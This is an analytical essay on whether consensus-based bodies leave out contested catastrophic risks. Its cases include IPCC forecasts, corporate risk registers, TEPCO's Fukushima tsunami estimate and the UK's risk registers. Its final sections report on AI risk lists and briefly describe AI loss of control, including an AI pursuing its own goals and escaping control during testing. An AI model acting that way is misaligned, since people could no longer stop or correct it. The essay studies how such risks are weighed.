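| 2001 | Temperature since 1990 | Up 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| 2007 | Arctic late-summer ice almost gone by late this century in some models | Far less ice in 2007 than in the models' worst case, and another record low in 2012 |

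The only clear overestimates come from the IPCC's first report. Pielke (2008) found that sea level had risen faster than forecast in two of the three reports he checked, and that temperature forecasts after 1990 were roughly on target. He concluded that newer forecasts were not obviously better than older ones. Brysse and colleagues concluded from the same figures that the panel's forecasts since 1990 had been either right or too low. According to Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*, a later paper by Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave similarly found that temperature forecasts in the 2001 and 2007 reports were accurate, while the central sea-level forecasts were about 60 per cent too low.

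Short comparisons can mislead. The 2001 sea-level forecast looks poor against 14 years of data, but the 2007 authors warned that natural variation might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003. The critics have turned out to be right about sea level, because the fast rise did not fade, and in 2024 NASA researchers showed that the rate had doubled over 30 years. The Arctic comparison has held up less well. The record low of 2012 still stood in 2025, so anyone who judged the models in 2012 would have thought them worse than they now appear.

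Törnqvist and Dangendorf's check covers the longest period and is more favourable to the panel. The 1995 forecast was only about a centimetre too low after 30 years, partly because two errors offset each other. Its figure for melting ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low, so its figure for other contributions must have been roughly a centimetre too high. Over a longer period the ice sheets could matter much more, and the errors may not keep cancelling out.

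Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) compared the regional sea-level forecasts in the IPCC's 2013 report with satellite measurements. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, they report that the forecasts were too high in some regions and too low in others, and tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water.

The comparisons are also not fully independent, because several use the same satellite record of sea level, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they cover a small share of climate forecasts. In 2007 the IPCC judged that humans had "more likely than not" contributed to stronger hurricanes, and ten experts who reviewed the question in 2010 were slightly more cautious. The panel's forecasts left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen soils hold about twice as much carbon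 as the atmosphere. That omission can only make a forecast too low, but nobody had yet measured by how much.

None of this tests how the panel handles tail risks. A forecast of 8 centimetres followed by a rise of 9 does not show whether the panel gave enough weight to the collapse of an ice sheet. Such a collapse may have a small probability in any century, so even a panel that ignored it would probably look accurate for decades. The panel's central forecasts have leaned modestly towards understatement for sea level and sea ice, and little or not at all for temperature. For extreme outcomes, the only evidence is what the panel chose to publish.

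### Errors on the alarming side

The best-known mistake in the 2007 report exaggerated a danger. Working Group II's chapter on Asia suggested that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, and no peer-reviewed research supported it. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated. Sceptics took the error as proof of alarmism, and the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures that year.

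The false date appeared in a chapter of the full report and never reached the summary that governments approved line by line. This fits the claim that agreement filters out false entries, because the error was in the sentence with the fewest readers before publication. But it is a single example, and reviewers had questioned the date without getting it removed. *Sea Level in IPCC* (Pielke 2010) ran under a headline that called the panel's sea-level forecasts "far worse" than the glacier error. Eric Steig, a climate scientist, objected that Pielke had turned a complaint about excessive caution into an attack on the panel as a whole.

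A larger dispute concerns emissions. Many climate impact studies use the RCP8.5 scenario, in which greenhouse gas emissions keep growing quickly and the world warms by nearly 5 °C by 2100. In *Emissions: the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers had wrongly treated this scenario as the expected future. RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use, and they thought existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. Impact studies that use RCP8.5 as the normal case overstate what is likely to happen, and the IPCC has assessed many of them. Brysse and colleagues had counted emissions among the panel's underestimates, because emissions tracked the highest scenario in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis.

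When a group cannot agree on a probability, its readers' beliefs depend heavily on which cases it publishes by default. In 2007 Working Group I did not assess how likely any emissions scenario was, and it asked readers of its summary to consider all six "equally sound". By declining to choose between them, the panel invited confusion, and many researchers took the extreme scenario, which stayed in the table next to the others, as the forecast. The panel gave no probabilities for ice flow either, but it left the extreme case out of the table, and many readers assumed there was none.

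### Worst cases in later reports

In its 2013 report, the IPCC wrote that sea level rise could go well above the likely range if the parts of Antarctica's ice that rest below sea level collapsed. It had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre by 2100.

Soon afterwards Rob DeConto, a glaciologist, and others developed a more alarming possibility. As UMass Amherst's *Rob DeConto Quoted in 'New York Times' Article* describes it, floating ice shelves melt and leave sheer ice cliffs facing the sea. The cliffs are too tall to support themselves, so large pieces break off and expose taller cliffs behind them, and the collapse speeds up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Figuring out the most realistic projections for sea-level rise* (2024), a cliff would fail this way only if it stood about 100 metres above the water and the ice was about 800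 metres thick in all.

The 2021 report included this contested hazard in its summary. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out. The summary's chart of future sea level shows this possibility as a separate dashed curve above the others. The report calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", a category that covers abrupt changes in ocean currents as well as the collapse of ice sheets. It states that these belong in risk assessment even when nobody can give them a probability.

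This is close to what O'Reilly and colleagues had suggested the 2007 authors could do, and governments approved it line by line under the same procedure. A consensus requirement can therefore allow a report to include a disputed catastrophe if the participants agree on how to label it. Scientists who doubted the cliff collapse could accept a sentence saying it could not be ruled out, since that did not commit them to believing in it. The median forecasts hardly changed, and *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (2023) finds good agreement between those in the 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports.

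The high curve may now exaggerate the danger. Mathieu Morlighem, an earth scientist at Dartmouth College, and colleagues found evidence that the physics behind the panel's extreme projection is inaccurate. In Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024), Morlighem says that planners look at such projections when they consider building sea walls or moving people away from the coast, so an error has real consequences. He adds that all of his team's projections still show the ice sheet retreating rapidly. The curve also depends on very high emissions that Hausfather and Peters think implausible. Including it was still not a mistake, because the panel labelled it a low-confidence extreme. If the cliff mechanism turns out to be wrong, a later panel can remove the curve and explain why.

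Other researchers believe the panel still pays too little attention to catastrophe. Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mention different amounts of warming in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022). They found that the reports had come to concentrate on warming of 2 °C or less, and that higher warming received little attention relative to its likelihood. Luke Kemp and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the counting study, argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had barely studied whether climate change could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. They asked the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

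Counting mentions measures attention, and attention can shift for good reasons. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. Kemp and colleagues accept that the targets are one reason for the neglect. They also cite the culture of least drama and suggest that the panel's consensus process may make it worse, but they don't test this. Their complaint is compatible with the one about RCP8.5, because researchers may have too often treated a very hot scenario as the expected future and still have seldom asked whether such heat could cause a food system or a state to collapse.

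The IPCC's next assessment will give more space to low-likelihood events. In early 2025 governments agreed the outline of Working Group I's report, which includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The author teams first met in December 2025. By then, governments had still not decided when the reports should appear.

### How much the agreement rule explains

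Inadequate models and measurements explain a good part of the record of understatement. The forecasts of Arctic sea ice came from climate models, and no committee had to agree on their output. The sea-level forecasts were low for a similar reason. Scientists later found that the upper ocean had absorbed 50 per cent more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations had suggested, and water expands as it warms. Without a consensus requirement, the IPCC would have used the same models and made most of the same errors.

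The limits of ice-sheet models cannot be the whole explanation for West Antarctica, because other methods existed. *A new view on sea level rise* (Rahmstorf, 2010) describes one that does not use an ice-sheet model. It assumes that the rate of sea-level rise is proportional to how much the world has warmed, and works out the proportion from past records. This gives a higher forecast, but it assumes that ice will respond in future as it did before. Such studies were new in 2006, and some missed the deadline for the 2007 report, although their methods and findings had reached the writing team.

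Later assessments suggest that timing mattered. According to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, four assessments published after the 2007 report all concluded that seas could rise by more than a metre by 2100. They included one by a Dutch government commission and one on Antarctica by an international scientific committee. These groups also had to agree on a text, so the need for agreement alone did not prevent high figures. However, they had more studies to draw on, and some had a different task. The Dutch commission was advising one client on how high to build flood defences, and Patt's older comparison of climate reports found that advisers to a particular client discussed the ice sheet more often than consensus panels did.

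Political pressure probably made some scientists more careful. The ozone chemist Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, for making others cautious. But the approved 2007 summary contained stronger warnings about ice than the scientists' draft, so any such influence came before governments began to negotiate.

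The agreement rule most clearly affected the decision to publish no figure for rapid ice flow. The 2007 team gave "no consensus" as a reason, whereas a single expert adviser could have offered a rough number with a warning. But the rule did not force this omission, because IPCC colleagues published ranges on questions that divided them. The 2007 team lacked an accepted way of reporting a possibility without endorsing it, which the panel had by 2021.

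Jonathan Shanklin gave the testimony most favourable to the critics. Besides warning about crying wolf, he suggested that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. If that is true, the panel's process removes information its members already have, and better models would not fix the problem. Shanklin was giving his impression, without a survey to support it. A direct test would be to ask ice-sheet experts individually for their estimates and compare the answers with the published range.

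## Whether companies and governments left out hazards because people disagreed

Companies and governments leave less evidence of their disagreements than the IPCC, which publishes its drafts. Most keep their risk registers private, and few record the hazards that someone proposed and the group rejected. Hardly anyone has varied the number of people who must agree and compared the resulting registers. The evidence is therefore mostly histories of disasters and counts of hazards missing from published documents.

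Disaster investigations and counts of missing hazards can both mislead. Investigators write about hazards that became disasters, and seldom study disputed hazards that an institution dropped and that never happened. A count can show that a hazard is missing from hundreds of documents, but not whether anyone proposed it, or whether colleagues doubted it or gave it a low score. An omission supports critics of consensus requirements only if someone raised the hazard, informed people disagreed about it, and the institution left it out because they disagreed.

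### How companies settle their scores

Large companies assess the risks of the whole business together, a practice called enterprise risk management. Curtis and Carey (2012) describe the usual method in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide for COSO, which publishes advice on risk and fraud on behalf of five American accounting and finance associations. Business units contribute to a long list of risks. Assessors then score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and often for how vulnerable the company is and how fast the harm would arrive.

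Curtis and Carey prefer workshops to interviews and surveys because people from different departments know different things. In a data breach, for example, computer specialists, lawyers, press officers and operations managers may each understand a different part of the problem. Workshops work only if participants share what they alone know, and most of the groups with divided information in Stasser and Titus's experiments failed to do this. Curtis and Carey accept that workshops may go badly in companies that suppress "divergent opinions", and they suggest using surveys when people do not speak openly. But survey respondents who answer separately never hear one another's reasons.

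The guide has no procedure for a workshop that cannot agree on a score. In its worked example, the illustrative company gives supply chain disruption 4.8 for impact and 3.7 for likelihood. The scales have only whole numbers, so somebody has presumably averaged several people's scores, which is the usual solution. For different kinds of harm, the guide instead recommends using the highest score. A risk that reaches level 5 on any one kind, such as deaths or financial loss, gets 5 for impact however low it scores on the others. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of a single alarmed assessor, even though a single extreme consequence counts in full.

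In the same example, the company starts with 60 risks and reports 12 to its board. None of the 12 scores below 3.3 for likelihood, and a score of 3 means the event happens about once in 25 to 50 years. The board would hear about exchange-rate fluctuations, with an impact of 2.7, but not about anything the assessors considered rare. Curtis and Carey recommend reviewing the first ranking by impact alone, but a company that skipped this review could leave rare catastrophes out of its report to the board.

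The international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, includes methods that protect individual judgement better than an open workshop does, such as the Delphi study and the nominal group technique. In the nominal group technique, participants write down their ideas in silence, discuss them as a group, and then vote privately.

Who gives the scores matters as well as how the company combines them. Almost all the organisations in NC State's *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (2015) asked their most senior executives for scores, and only a few asked board members. A specialist several levels down may have no part in the scoring, so the company can reach agreement without hearing that person's objection.

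### The pandemic that most companies did not mention

US law requires public companies to describe the risks that could harm shareholders, usually in a section of the annual report called "Risk Factors". In 2018, 2,427 companies outside healthcare and related industries filed reports with this section, and only 509 of them (21 per cent) used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS" or "infectious disease" in it. The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6 per cent of the reports, and "coronavirus" in none.

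These companies had good reason to list almost every risk, because shareholders can sue over one that managers concealed. The retailer Sears Hometown filled 19 pages with risks. Southwest Airlines listed fires, floods, tornadoes, acts of war and computer viruses, but no disease. Many of these events are also improbable, so a low likelihood score does not explain why it left out disease.

Disagreement does not explain the omission either. The World Health Organization had warned of a pandemic for years, and there had been recent outbreaks of SARS, swine flu and Ebola. Few informed people would have denied that a pandemic could happen or that it would hurt an airline.

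The pattern of mentions suggests that most managers did not think of a pandemic. Three-quarters of restaurant and hotel companies mentioned disease, and so did two-thirds of food companies, whose business depends on hygiene. The four companies that mentioned it most often sold mainly in Asia, where SARS had done the most damage. Fewer than 6 per cent of oil companies mentioned it, and oil shares then fell by nearly 60 per cent between 3 February and 23 March 2020, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that fall. The industries with the most warnings did slightly better than the rest, which suggests that managers had not foreseen which industries a pandemic would hurt.

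Some managers may have thought of a pandemic and preferred not to mention it. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a German university's summary of a study by Keno Theile, Kai Hoberg and Alexander Himme, reports that share prices fell at companies that had disclosed the risk when the pandemic came. A finance director who expected that reaction would have had a reason not to disclose the risk. But nobody has shown that managers expected it in 2018, and some companies may have listed a pandemic in their internal risk registers but not in their annual reports. The best-supported explanation is still that nobody raised the risk.

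### Warnings that stopped below the board

In other companies, somebody did raise the hazard. *Roads to Ruin*, a 2011 study by Atkins, Fitzsimmons and Parsons for the British risk managers' association Airmic, examined 18 corporate crises, including Enron, Northern Rock and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. It found that staff often knew about a danger that the directors did not. It also describes a risk "glass ceiling" that prevented risk managers and internal auditors from reporting on dangers created by people above them.

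Wiring made in different countries for the Airbus A380 did not fit together when the airliner's sections reached the assembly line. Middle managers hid the problem from senior managers for six months, and it cost between €3 billion and €5 billion. At the French bank Société Générale, 75 internal alerts between June 2006 and early 2008 should have exposed the unauthorised trading of Jérôme Kerviel, who lost the bank nearly €5 billion. The compliance officer could not challenge Kerviel or get the attention of Kerviel's superiors.

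Neither case involved a dispute between informed people about whether the danger existed. The Airbus managers knew that the wiring did not fit, and the bank's staff mostly failed to look for the danger. These companies lost warnings because every level of management could stop them, as Sah and Stiglitz's model of a hierarchy predicts.

Disagreement may have mattered at Shell. Its internal auditors warned that bonuses linked to oil reserves could tempt staff to exaggerate the reserves, and Shell later admitted that it had overstated them by about 23 per cent. Atkins and colleagues could not tell from outside the company whether executives ignored the warning or considered it and judged it wrong. Only the second would count as rejecting the warning because of disagreement.

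The chocolate maker Cadbury is a clearer case of a disputed hazard. It stopped requiring zero salmonella and accepted a low level that it believed was safe. People inside the company seem to have agreed with one another, while the outsiders who disagreed had no say in the decision. Cadbury later recalled a million chocolate bars.

*Roads to Ruin* cannot show how common any of this is because it covers only companies that got into trouble, with no comparison group of companies that received similar warnings and escaped harm. It also leaves out natural catastrophes and environmental disasters, where companies are most likely to face hazards that are improbable, severe and disputed.

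### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station is the clearest test. The plant's operator had a written estimate of the hazard, scientists disputed the theory behind it, and judges later examined who had decided what. The Supreme Court of Japan (2022) set out most of the facts when it ruled on whether the state owed compensation to former nearby residents.

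The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In February 2002, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating the largest tsunami that a nuclear plant should be able to withstand. The committee included researchers from the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and from other power companies. The method started from past tsunamis and placed no tsunami source in the Japan Trench off Fukushima.

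Five months later, the government's Earthquake Research Committee reached a different conclusion. It considered "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking but a large wave follows. One devastated the coast north of Fukushima in 1896. The committee thought a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance for the whole stretch at about 20 per cent within 30 years.

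In 2006 the nuclear regulator told power companies to recheck their plants, taking account of tsunamis that were possible but extremely rare. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to apply the civil engineers' method to the earthquake the government committee had described. Around April 2008 the affiliate reported that water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the south-eastern edge of the site and stand about 2.6 metres deep beside the reactor 4 building.

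TEPCO began studying countermeasures. That July Sakae Muto, deputy head of its nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for its view, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). TEPCO then put off protective measures while the society studied the committee's evaluation.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan, sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Water up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the main buildings and disabled the emergency power supply. Operators could not cool the fuel in the three reactors that had been running, hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

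#### Was the science disputed?

TEPCO's defenders can point to real doubts about the 2002 evaluation. It relied on three historical tsunami earthquakes, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and some experts disagreed with the committee's interpretation of the first two. Some also thought such earthquakes were less likely in the southern part of the trench because it differed from the northern part. In March 2003 the committee itself graded the reliability of its findings on both location and probability as C, meaning "slightly low". An executive who knew this could reasonably have wanted a second opinion before paying for a sea wall.

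Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented from the Supreme Court's judgment, thought these doubts did not excuse the delay. The committee had discussed the rival views before publishing and explained why it rejected them. The low grade reflected a shortage of earthquake data, not evidence that the hazard was absent. Miura also criticised the civil engineers' approach because working from past tsunamis in small areas overlooks places where none has happened yet. Miura thought nuclear safety rules covered rare dangers on which scientists had no established view.

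The other judges ruled for the state without deciding who was right about the science. They reasoned that if the state had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would have built a sea wall against the tsunami it had calculated. That wall would have protected mainly the south-eastern side, but in 2011 the water also came over the eastern side and was about twice as deep as estimated. One of these judges, Hiroyuki Kanno, still thought that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the evaluation and consider protection.

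Other courts disagreed about blame. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) describes how citizen review commissions forced the prosecution of three executives, including Muto, for criminal negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. Newsday reported that the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025 because it found that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The third executive had died by then.

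In a separate case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ruled in July 2022 that the evaluation had "considerable scientific reliability". It ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, believed to be the largest award of damages in Japanese history, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025.

#### Did the dispute need settling first?

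A rough calculation suggests that TEPCO could have acted without waiting for the scientists to agree. A 20 per cent chance in 30 years is about 0.7 per cent a year. If only a quarter of such earthquakes struck close enough to flood the plant, and a sceptic gave the committee's theory a one in ten chance of being right, the chance of a flood would still be nearly 2 in 10,000 a year. International safety guidance, which Miura cited, limits the chance of severe core damage at an existing reactor to about 1 in 10,000 a year from all causes combined.

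This does not prove that the plant broke the limit, because a flood does not always destroy a reactor. Justice Koichi Kusano concluded that the plant would probably have survived the tsunami TEPCO had calculated, but he admitted he was horrified by how much that conclusion depended on luck. For example, reactor 4 was closest to the point where the water would have come in, and its fuel happened to be in a storage pool when the earthquake struck. Even a strong sceptic therefore had reason to keep the hazard on a list and look for cheap precautions in the meantime.

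Of the three possible causes, refusal through disagreement fits best. The hazard was raised, and scoring was not the problem, because TEPCO calculated the height of the water and studied countermeasures. A company that relied on a frequency scale like the one in Curtis and Carey's guide might well have dropped the hazard, since an event expected about once in 135 years would get the lowest likelihood score.

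Yet there was no agreement rule in the ordinary sense. The government committee had to approve a common text, and it published the disputed hazard with a reliability grade. At TEPCO, one executive could make the decision, and the company put it off. Muto's referral worked like an agreement rule in practice because it made action depend on further expert support, and TEPCO's own researchers had sat on the engineers' committee. A company that would have to pay for the protection also has an obvious motive to cite a scientific dispute. The judgments do not establish how much Muto doubted the science or how much the cost of accepting it mattered.

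### How the British government chooses its scenarios

The department that owns a risk has the most influence over the risk's entry in the UK's national register, because it writes the reasonable worst-case scenario for the classified assessment behind the register. Under the guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a Cabinet Office unit could challenge a scenario, but independent expert groups reviewed only the risks that cut across the most areas.

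Officials then score the scenario from 0 to 5 for each of several kinds of harm, such as deaths, injuries and economic cost. The Cabinet Office combines these scores into a single impact score. Depending on the formula, a hazard that is catastrophic in one respect and mild in others may be rated moderate, whereas Curtis and Carey's method would give it the top score.

Even if no one vetoes a hazard, it can stay on the register in only a mild version, and every later stage, from scoring to planning, will start from that version.

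### The pandemic that Britain planned for

The UK's 2017 public risk register covered new infectious diseases like Covid-19 but greatly underestimated how many people one could kill. It had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other new infectious diseases. It estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that another new disease could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19, which belonged in the second entry, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, more than 2,000 times the register's upper estimate.

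The retired judge Heather Hallett chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, which questioned 68 witnesses for its first report and could compel people to hand over documents. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, concluded that the UK was "ill prepared" for a catastrophic emergency of any kind, although people at home and abroad had thought it one of the best-prepared countries. The report identified five flaws in how the government had assessed risks:

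- It relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely that scenario was.
- It concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and neglected ways of stopping its spread.
- It did not consider properly how one risk could set off or worsen others.
- It paid too little attention to long-term risks and to vulnerable people.
- It did not connect the assessment of risks closely enough to a strategy and to the resources needed to carry it out.

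The first two flaws made each other worse. Flu spreads so quickly that planners expected to manage an epidemic and had little hope of preventing one. Britain therefore had no testing, tracing and isolation system that it could expand quickly, though such a system would have been more useful against a coronavirus than against flu. Planning for shared consequences was not enough, because the two diseases had similar effects on hospitals and mortuaries but called for different responses in the first weeks.

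The inquiry found that advisers and advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, that too few outsiders challenged them, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. It also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough. It did not describe a committee that had blocked a coronavirus scenario because its members could not agree. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, has said that the country's infectious disease experts did not really believe that SARS, or another disease like it, would reach Britain from Asia.

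Some health officials had considered a coronavirus outbreak, and in 2016 they ran an exercise called Alice that rehearsed one caused by the MERS virus. The problem was that officials planned for a mild version of the hazard, and the single-scenario method and a widely shared belief explain that better than open disagreement does. Requiring less agreement would have helped only if someone who doubted the mild scenario had been willing to say so. If advisers kept quiet because they expected colleagues to reject their doubts, the pressure to agree did play a part, but the inquiry's findings don't show how many had doubts.

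Planners with money for only one detailed plan in 2016 would have had good reason to choose flu. Influenza had caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2009, while SARS had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide before health workers stopped it. The planners' mistake was to treat the most likely pandemic as the only serious one. Hallett recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and use red teams, outsiders who challenge official assumptions.

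### Scenarios and AI in the newest register

British governments have changed the register considerably since the pandemic. Starting with the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the underlying assessment became continuous, with departments reassessing risks more often. The 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026). That edition rates a pandemic as potentially catastrophic and highly likely. Only the loss of drinking water or failure of water infrastructure ranks as high, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article by BCI, an association of business continuity managers.

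Other government assessments now supplement the register. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the government's health protection agency, UKHSA, covers diseases and other health emergencies in more detail than the register but looks only five years ahead. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 dangers that build up over the medium or long term, which the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies. These slower dangers now get more coverage than in 2023, when the government left them out of the public register to keep it usable for emergency planners.

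According to Defence Online's account of the 2026 register, AI makes cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system is more disputed. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, and that the analysis of chronic risks covered them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

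Jarvis did not suggest that officials doubted or disagreed about the hazard. But classifying AI as a chronic risk can affect which version of the hazard they assess. The guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry told departments to write a chronic risk's scenario as a rise or fall in that risk over a set period. If officials still follow that instruction, they can describe AI becoming gradually more dangerous, but have no obvious place to describe a sudden catastrophe, its likely death toll or the department that would respond. The classified assessment may contain such a scenario. If it does not, the public documents don't show whether officials thought a gradual scenario more realistic or could not agree on a sudden one.

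## Whether AI risk lists leave out contested catastrophes

The best-known contested tail risk in AI is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot stop or correct it. Some specialists think this could happen within a few years and could end in human extinction. Others think today's methods cannot produce a machine with aims of its own. If consensus requirements remove disputed catastrophes, loss of control should appear less often on lists that many people had to approve than on lists that needed no approval. Researchers and expert panels have compiled AI risk lists of both kinds.

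### Collecting risks without a vote

A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the AI Risk Repository, which does not require agreement that a risk is real before including it. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team searched for published documents that classify AI risks and copied the risks into a database. The original search found 17,288 documents, of which 43 qualified. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The 74 documents yielded 1,725 risks. The team sorted 1,506 of these into 24 categories, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The rest were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

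A risk needs to appear in only one qualifying document to enter the database. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer or deserve rights, has its own category although only two of the 74 documents discuss it. Multi-agent risks, in which AI systems collude or set off one another's failures, appear in 7 per cent of the documents.

The average document covers eight of the 24 categories. If each document voted for every category it covers, there would be about 600 votes, and a category would need 38 for a majority. No more than about 16 categories could get that many, so the vote would remove at least eight, regardless of their severity.

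But a document may omit a category that its authors have not rejected, because most authors limit their subject in advance. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) describes nine newly added documents. Two of them classify reported incidents, one using 499 failures of generative AI and the other 135 incidents involving chatbots. A list based on reported incidents cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened. Another of the nine covers only catastrophic risks and lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI makes loss of control one of its four main types of risk.

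The repository's entry rules also affect the count. Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single kind of risk, a rule they added after registering their plan. The rule was reasonable because they wanted broad classifications, but it excludes any paper devoted entirely to loss of control. If contested catastrophes attract more specialised writing than everyday harms do, the repository understates the attention those catastrophes get.

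More than three-quarters of the documents cover AI system safety, a group of categories that includes loss of control. The group also includes unreliable systems and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, so a document can count towards the total without mentioning a catastrophe. Timing may matter too, since about 62 per cent of the risks arise after a company releases a system and only 13 per cent before, while the rest span both periods or have no specified timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that this emphasis may lead people to overlook threats that arise during development, and a system could escape control during testing.

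Slattery told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, in 2024 that decision-makers who relied on incomplete lists might "develop collective blind spots". A database of 1,725 risks reduces that danger, but it includes no likelihood or severity estimates for any of them. Defenders of agreement rules predict this drawback. An official can find both loss of control and plagiarism in the database, but no help in deciding which to deal with first.

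### How 272 experts rated the risks

Several of the same researchers then asked experts to rate the 24 categories in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the spread of answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings.

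Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

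The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with the category closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
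| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | No more than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, five remained above 10 per cent and all 24 remained above 5 per cent.

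Ranking the risks by average severity made loss of control less prominent, although the experts clearly did not dismiss it. They thought AI pursuing its own goals was more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, yet of the two, only false information is in the top five. The scale counts a catastrophe as 5 and a "severe" harm, such as several hundred thousand deaths, as 4, so the chance of something far worse than a million deaths adds little to the average. Scoring in a risk matrix shrinks large differences in impact in much the same way.

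The same category also just misses being one of the five risks that stay above 10 per cent with precautions, which Saeri and colleagues highlight in their abstract. They call 10 per cent a reference level, not an objective threshold, and their margins of error are mostly about five points or more on each side, so the difference between 9 and 11 per cent means little. A reader of the abstract could still conclude that the experts thought loss of control mostly manageable. One of the five risks, dangerous capabilities, partly covers loss of control, since its definition includes mass harm by AI systems that act against human wishes.

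### How far the experts agreed

Delphi studies usually look for convergence, but this one did so only for some questions. The researchers found consensus on who was vulnerable to a risk, or responsible for it, when at least 90 per cent of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly on the median. For severity, they averaged the experts' probabilities without testing for consensus. Disagreement therefore could not have removed a risk from the severity results, and a high average there does not show that the experts agreed.

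The published margins of error give a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, 120 experts claimed knowledge, and the average estimate was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. If the interval comes from resampling the experts, which is the usual method, the individual estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since no estimate could be below zero, a spread this wide means that some experts gave very high figures, and probably that most gave figures below the average.

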